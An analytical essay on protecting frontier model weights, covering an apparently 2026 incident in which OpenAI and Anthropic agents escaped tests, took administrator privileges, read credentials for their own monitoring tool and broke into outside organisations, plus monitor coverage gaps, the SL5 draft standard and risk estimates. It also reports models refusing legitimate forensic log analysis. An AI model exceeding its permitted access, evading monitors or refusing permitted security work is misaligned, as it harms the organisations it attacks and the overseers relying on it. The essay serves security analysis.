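OpenAI was much slower to work out what had happened. In May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents caused an outage on 4 July that revealed they had gained administrator privileges, and OpenAI revoked those privileges and carried on. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about the intrusion. It did not connect its own models to the intrusion until 20 July, after a new alert about activity inside its systems.

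People read the alert of 27 June but misjudged it, so the incident resembles Target's breach more than a failure of sensors. Their mistake was partly excusable, because hacking looks normal in a test of hacking ability.

Anthropic had also missed break-ins by its models. When it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, it found that they had broken into three organisations, starting as early as April (Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI and Anthropic are among the few companies with frontier weights to guard, so their slowness is better evidence about weight security than Hugging Face's speed. The evidence is still imperfect, because a company may watch its test environments less closely than the systems that hold its weights.

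Inside OpenAI's systems, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that was supposed to detect them. A human thief with the same access would have been close to causing a common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats several controls. OpenAI's technical report therefore recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal, much as RAND did in 2024.

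### Reading every alert

CISA's red teams often escaped notice because nobody read the alerts. AI could largely fix this. A person can't investigate 1,000 false alarms a day, but a model can check each one and look for connections between them. AI helps less with alerts like OpenAI's, where somebody has to decide whether a suspicion justifies stopping valuable work.

Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable for the forensic work, but they refused much of it because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. A frontier AI company can avoid such refusals by preparing one of its own models in advance. For other companies, Anthropic widened access in October to models with reduced safeguards, which it offers to security teams it has vetted.

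Removing an intruder still takes people. Michael Dalton of OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference in August that fully automated attacks now exist, but that nobody has demonstrated fully automated defence. At Hugging Face, AI flagged the intrusion and analysed the evidence, but staff worked around the clock to repair the damage.

Fast attacks make slow response a serious weakness. If the 13 hours at Hugging Face covered eight equal stages, each would last a little over an hour and a half, and a team that needs half a day to respond would almost always be too late. The same delay would make almost no difference against a spy who spends ten days on each stage. AI therefore does the most damage to defenders who detect well but respond slowly.

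### Who gains, and when

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, thinks AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. The Center for AI Safety expects that strengthening computer security will take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster. Both judgements reflect the extra work defenders have to do after finding a flaw. An attacker can use the flaw at once, but a defender has to confirm it, write and test a repair, and get it installed everywhere. AI has so far sped up finding flaws more than it has sped up the rest of this work.

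In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days, delays in patching matter a great deal because finding flaws gives the defender almost no protection until it patches them. When each side has found nine of ten flaws, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws if the defender has patched all nine it found, but 8.1 if the defender has patched only one.

Anthropic argues that defenders will gain in the end, because developers will be able to catch flaws before they release their software. A developer can search code before any outsider sees it, so nobody can exploit the flaws it removes then. Mozilla's 271 fixes are a good sign that this can work for a large and much-studied program.

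The two positions are compatible, since one is mostly about the present and the other about the future. They differ over how long the transition will last, which depends on whether repairs speed up and whether new code adds flaws as fast as developers remove them. For software in general, the pessimists currently have the better evidence, because the backlog of unrepaired flaws has been growing. The optimists' case is based on a few organisations with the staff to act on what AI finds.

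For model weights, a long transition is costly even if defenders win eventually, because a later patch doesn't undo a theft.

### A company that controls its own software

An AI company is better placed than most organisations to find and fix flaws in its software. It can search its code with its newest model before outsiders have anything as good. It also employs the people who write the fixes and runs the servers that need them, so it can avoid most of the delays that slow open-source maintainers. A rich software company with few routes to the asset it is protecting probably has the best chance of fixing nearly every flaw on those routes.

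However, no AI company controls all the software and hardware it depends on. Anthropic says that the open-source projects it has scanned underpin much of its own infrastructure, and it also depends on cloud providers and chipmakers. Even when a company controls a system, it may not fix flaws quickly. Axios reports that on 19 July, agents inside OpenAI took over a machine that still had a recently disclosed flaw.

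Suppose a fifth of the serious flaws near the weights are in other people's software. The company fixes its own flaws in one day, and the rest take 43 days, Verizon's median for flaws already under attack. The average flaw stays open for 9.4 days, and that fifth accounts for over 90% of the total exposure. Fixing its own code faster would hardly help. The company would do better to keep outside software away from the weights, or to patch its own copies of open-source programs without waiting for the maintainers, though it would then have to maintain those copies itself.

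Better code also doesn't stop an employee who has permission to read the weights, or an intruder with a stolen signing key like the one in the Microsoft case. The company's own AI agents are a newer version of the same problem, because they work inside its network and may have access that an outside intruder would need weeks to obtain. An egress limit still helps against many of these threats, because working faster doesn't let an intruder send more data through a capped connection.

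## How well AI companies protect weights now, and what stopping a state would take

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to hold off criminal gangs and insiders. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. If those sources are right, both companies are at least one level short of SL4, the first level RAND intended to defend against state operations.

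### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently confirm the newspaper's report.

Anthropic's objection has some merit. An assessor without access can learn which controls a company says it has, but can't check how well they work. The assessor may also underrate a company that has unpublished controls, or overrate one that has unpublished exceptions.

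But Anthropic's own statements point to much the same level. The company protects its most capable models to ASL-3, a standard on its own scale of AI Safety Levels that differs from RAND's SL3. In its February report, Anthropic excluded three groups from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". A footnote defines these insiders broadly, as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can ask for temporary access.

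RAND's SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders as well as outside criminals. A company that achieved exactly what Anthropic aims for would meet SL3's standard for outside criminals, but an employee who works with the weights could still steal them. "At or just below" SL3 is a fair description of that level of security, whether or not RAND saw the internal systems.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* kept state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope and said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop them. Anthropic's admission about itself is credible because it is embarrassing. The claim about its competitors is weaker evidence, since Anthropic can't inspect their systems and looks better if everyone has the same problem. "Out of scope" means only that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop these attackers, and its counterintelligence hiring shows that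 it is trying to make their work harder.

Anthropic expects the gap to widen for a while. It thinks models are improving faster than defences, so attackers who want the weights will become more capable. It also thinks its stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive, because they make it harder to get the model's abilities any other way.

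In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objected to Anthropic's continued use of ASL-3 because of a model that outsiders had not known about. That model, "Model 2", is for internal use only, so a state that stole it would get something customers cannot buy. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest externally available model at the time. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

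### What the companies have promised

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. One test for the second group is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's own research staff at a competitive cost.

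SL4 is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped to improve its security while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It promises to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. Its own plan for the weapons threshold is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and much closer monitoring of its own AI development.

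The policy also makes the required level depend on politics. If rival developers all accepted a credible safety regime, they would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. In the formula for the intruder's dilemma, such an agreement would reduce the number of campaigns, which a company can't do by improving its sensors. However, the agreement would be hard to make credible because espionage is hard to verify.

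Other developers have tied security to capability too. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended security at about SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological or cyber attacks, and about SL4 for a model that could automate its own AI research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presented these levels as advice for the whole field. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 required strong safeguards before the company released a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and safeguards during development for a "Critical" one. These thresholds set when a company should have better security, but they are not evidence that the security will be ready by then.

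Both OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in people who know how states operate. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, and in August 2025 the company hired an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years to head its corporate security, Constantin reports. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

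Anthropic's roadmap sets dates for some ordinary security work. By July 2027, the company aims to finish most of the improvements on a long internal list, because security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". That reasoning is close to the defender's dilemma. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, which is closer to the intruder's dilemma.

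The second goal is far from met. According to the commentary on the August report, one of Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of the most consequential actions by its common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. If an agent misbehaved across 100 separate requests of the second kind, the monitor would have about an 18% chance of examining at least one of them. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

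In October, Anthropic announced that it had completed another goal, "world-class internal red-teaming", because an automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. Those comparisons tested its filters against biological weapons and involved no attempts to steal a model, so they aren't evidence about weight security.

### Incidents at AI companies

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

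This case fits the narrower version of the defender's dilemma. A hacker whom the company took for an amateur or a lone professional got in, but either failed to breach the inner systems or never tried. The loss still mattered, because a thief would look for algorithmic insights in research discussions.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection system to get a key that let them send requests to several models. One was Mythos Preview, which was then available only to selected organisations. The key worked for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the flaw the same day. Nobody accessed the weights or customers' data.

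The two-week delay before the response matters more than the 90 minutes the response took. The response was faster than almost any in the breach records, but the delay was about the same as Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because the contractors worked in a supplier's environment and Anthropic presumably watches its weights more closely.

The access let people use the model without its usual restrictions but didn't give them a copy of it. thezvi thought the main danger was distillation, and Anthropic checked the logs of what these users had asked. This blog post and the commentary on the August report both rely on Anthropic's disclosure of the same event, so neither confirms the other.

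A second incident in the August report is easy to confuse with the first because it also involved contractors and ended in April 2026. In this one, the biological filters failed for eleven months, affecting about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, but there was no break-in. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats it as the most serious disclosure in the report.

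AI companies' products have been easier to break into than the systems that store their model weights. In September, Rao (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that participants in a bug-hunting programme had used Claude to break into ChatGPT. An intruder who gets into a chatbot service may still be several stages away from the model's weights.

The most worrying evidence about detection comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. thezvi points out that the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that the company noticed only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure. If each run had given the company even an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing the problem, it would almost certainly have noticed during the tests. The misses must therefore have had a common cause, probably that nobody was looking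 for this kind of access.

Anthropic's record looks worse than its competitors' partly because it publishes these reports. thezvi found some of the contents alarming but came away slightly more positive, having expected mistakes at least as bad and less openness about them. A company with no published incidents may have better security or may just disclose less.

### What the lack of a known theft shows

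There is no publicly confirmed case of a spy or criminal breaking into a company and stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted apparently came from people the developers had given access to.

How reassuring this is depends on the thief. Criminals usually want money, so they would probably try to sell the weights, publish them or demand a ransom, and the public would often find out. A state could secretly run a stolen model in its own data centres for years.

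The lack of any known theft of a closed frontier model is decent evidence that criminals haven't stolen one, but almost no evidence about states. Suppose someone initially put the chance of a past theft by criminals at 20%, and thought 80% of such thefts would have become public by now. The lack of a known case should lower their estimate to about 5%. If they also started at 20% for a state, but thought only 10% of state thefts would have become public, their estimate should fall only to about 18%.

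OpenAI's silence about an intrusion in 2023 slightly weakens even the first inference. The company knew about the intrusion for more than a year before the public did, and decided it wasn't important enough to announce. A company that discovered the theft of its weights would have stronger reasons to tell the government, but also stronger commercial reasons to keep quiet.

The record shows nothing about future attempts either. Until recently, a state may have had little reason to use an OC5 operation to steal a chatbot's weights. It has more reason to steal a model that can do AI research or find weaknesses in encryption. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that American officials have said OpenAI and Anthropic developed software that can break certain encryption standards.

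### What SL4 and SL5 require

SL4 is harder than SL5 to combine with selling a model, because its hardware protections have to work on machines that serve customers all day. SL5 is simpler but more drastic, since it requires an isolated network for weights that aren't being used to serve customers.

The most detailed plan for stopping a state comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms contribute to its technical work. It thanks OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, among others, though they don't necessarily endorse the result. The task force published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. The draft covers only measures that a company has to begin years ahead.

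| Area | What the draft requires | What this does to a thief | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections, and a physical cap on data leaving the inner zones that hold the weights | Removes most remote routes and slows any copying | Training one model across several sites |
| Chips | Processors that protect the weights even if the server around them is compromised | Makes a stolen administrator's account much less useful | Current chips fall short, and new features take years |
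| Buildings | Shielded rooms built to American intelligence standards, with double-door entrances | Makes physical theft and eavesdropping harder | Construction time |
| People | Five grades of vetting, and two people of the top grade present at all times | Forces a dishonest insider to find an accomplice | Whether private vetting is good enough |
| Suppliers and data | Inspection of components, and quarantine for all data from outside | Reduces the chance of a hidden weakness | Nobody can yet detect harmful data reliably |

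The restrictions hinder researchers most in the inner zones, which the draft calls weight enclaves. Every program has to pass tests and carry a digital signature before it can run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Staff can still experiment quickly in the rest of the isolated network, including with research programs written by AI models, as long as the experiments stay in confined environments. But anyone who needs to work on the weights themselves has to do so inside an enclave. That includes researchers who study how models work internally, so the restrictions would slow some safety research as well as commercial development.

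Each enclave has to be in a single building. Any transfer too large for the enclave's outgoing data cap has to travel on an encrypted drive. A courier could deliver a terabyte in a day, far faster than a tightly capped connection could send it. The authors speculate that a company might train one model at several sites and exchange updates by courier every day. They don't know whether even good encryption can make a long-distance network link safe enough against a state.

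Several of these measures are valuable mainly because they fail independently. For example, links between buildings need two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the traffic.

The hardware is less ready than the buildings. On Nvidia's Blackwell processors, some of the protection still depends on the server's main processor, and commercial security guarantees don't cover physical attacks on the chip. An AI company can't fix this by itself. It has to persuade chipmakers to add features before a design is finished, or wait for the next one.

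An isolated network also can't serve the public over the internet. The draft is meant for developing, training and internally using models, and its authors expect these uses to matter more as companies earn more from automated research and less from selling answers. Model 2 would be a natural candidate for an isolated network because Anthropic doesn't intend to sell it. A company could keep such a model at SL5 while running its commercial models at a lower level in several clouds. A state could then try to steal the commercial models without attacking the isolated network.

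The draft standard covers research secrets as well as weights. A data cap does little to protect those secrets, so the draft relies more on vetting, shielded rooms and control over who may enter. It leaves out measures designed to stop models from copying themselves out of the company, although many of the same barriers would help.

### Government help

The draft calls its vetting system the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but leaves open whether that is strong enough. A government could help by sharing information about employees and threats, giving companies classified contracts, or passing new laws on vetting. Rosen also wants AI companies to have access to classified threat assessments and specialist advice.

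This kind of information could be more useful than another security product. If a company is the only target of an operation, an intelligence agency that has been watching the attackers may be the only outsider that can warn it.

Government clearance would not solve the insider problem, however, since the CIA had vetted the employee who took its hacking tools. Clearance reduces the number of dishonest employees, and monitoring and two-person rules limit what those who remain can do. The case for government help is therefore strongest for companies that have already put these controls in place themselves.

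### Time and slower research

The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, without expecting them to run at that level all the time from then on. It wants a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Six months is quick for such a large change, but a theft can take much less time. If a company has a 40% annual risk of losing its weights to a state, it has about a 23% chance of losing them during the switch. (The 40% is illustrative, like the probabilities in the rest of this section.) The company would therefore have to decide to switch well before training the model it wants to protect.

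In April 2026, Anthropic began a project to build a mock version of its research systems under extreme security. On 5 May, it moved the deadline from mid-May to the end of September so that the project's staff could work on ordinary improvements first. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks would be practical within one or two years, by which time powerful AI may exist.

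On 19 October, Anthropic announced that it had broadly met the goal. It had built prototypes of its most important workflows and run real workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The update doesn't include the size of the productivity loss, which is what other companies would most like to know. The prototypes lacked matching physical security because Anthropic had put other work first.

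The October plans are more optimistic than the May entry but narrower in scope. Running a finished model on an isolated network is easier than training one there, because training needs more data, more computers and more people who want to make changes. Anthropic has not said that it now considers full isolation feasible within one or two years.

If Anthropic's and the Task Force's forecasts are right, the models that most need protection will exist before the protection does. Anthropic thinks AI might be able to automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and it recommends SL4 for models that can do this. Its list of ordinary improvements has a target of July 2027, and the Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible one or two years after that. In the meantime, Anthropic could slow down, accept the risk or keep the model's use very limited.

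Even a company that takes theft seriously might hesitate to adopt isolation. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and isolation would slow its research by 10%, or 2.4 months over two years. Suppose isolation would also cut the chance that the rival steals its best model in that time from 50% to 15%. Since the company would lose its six-month lead in a theft, isolation would save it an average of 2.1 months. Considering only competition, the company would do slightly better without isolation.

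The result changes if the slowdown is 5%, or if the stolen model could help someone build a weapon. It also changes if every company accepts the same restrictions, because then no company falls behind by being careful. Neuberger's call for compulsory measures and Anthropic's refusal to commit alone are both responses to the risk of falling behind, though Anthropic's position leaves its weights less secure until others act. The slowdown is the most useful number to know, and Anthropic could measure it using its prototypes.

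### Can a private company hold out against a state?

The Task Force is among the optimists, but it says only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" a state's top-priority operations, and it admits that some of the necessary methods don't exist yet. It argues that solving the remaining problems depends mostly on starting early enough, with government support where private companies lack the means.

Pessimists can point to some experts on RAND's panel who thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Such an attacker can work on suppliers, buildings and people at the same time. Isolation removes the easiest routes but leaves the ones intelligence services have the most experience with. A private company also can't threaten a foreign government with retaliation or use spies to learn its plans.

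The two sides disagree most about whether a private company can find a few dozen employees who will resist years of pressure, and watch them closely enough to catch any who don't. If it can, isolation and a slow connection make the rest of the thief's job very hard. Otherwise, better chips and thicker walls only lead the attacker to concentrate on recruitment. The Task Force's own draft treats this as an open question, so the optimists have not yet won the most important point.

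Others would settle for making theft slower and more expensive. If improvements cut the annual risk of theft by a state from 40% to 10%, the median time until a theft would rise from about 16 months to about six and a half years. By then, the model would have lost most of its commercial and military value, though not its ability to help with a biological attack. Delay also gives companies time to prepare defences against what a stolen model could do.

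This middle view has the best support, because it doesn't depend on knowing whether SL5 would stop every attack. Its weakness as a policy is that a company can describe almost any improvement as raising the attacker's costs, so the policy needs a figure that someone could check.

People who discuss AI safety online have argued about one such figure, an 80% to 90% chance of keeping the weights from a state for two years. That is an annual theft risk of 5% to 11%. If the state makes ten independent attempts in that time, meeting the 80% target requires that each have at most about a 2.2% chance of success, and meeting the 90% target requires at most about 1%. RAND thinks a leading cyber power can mount more than 200 OC4 operations in two years, so ten attempts would be a small share of what it could do.

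If an attack had eight independent stages and the company responded immediately on detecting the intruder, it would need a 38% chance of detection at each stage to meet the lower target and 43% to meet the higher one. The chances estimated from dwell times were 39% for a typical intruder and 5.5% for a spy. The company would therefore need to detect spies about as reliably as most victims detect typical intruders, or seven to eight times as often at each stage as victims of espionage seem to now.

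It would also need very few shared weaknesses. A 15% chance of a lasting flaw that defeated every control would make the 90% target impossible, however good the sensors were. The 80% target would be possible only if each attempt had less than a 0.6% chance of succeeding in other ways.

The 80% target looks unrealistic for the models that companies sell today. They run in many places, and Anthropic doesn't claim to be able to stop a state or an employee with access to the weights. For an internal model on an isolated network, 80% is plausible against OC4 operations, because the network has few routes in and the data cap gives defenders days to respond. In an OC5 operation, the state may need only one attempt, and the company would need at least an 80% chance of defeating it. Nobody has published a test that comes close to measuring that chance.
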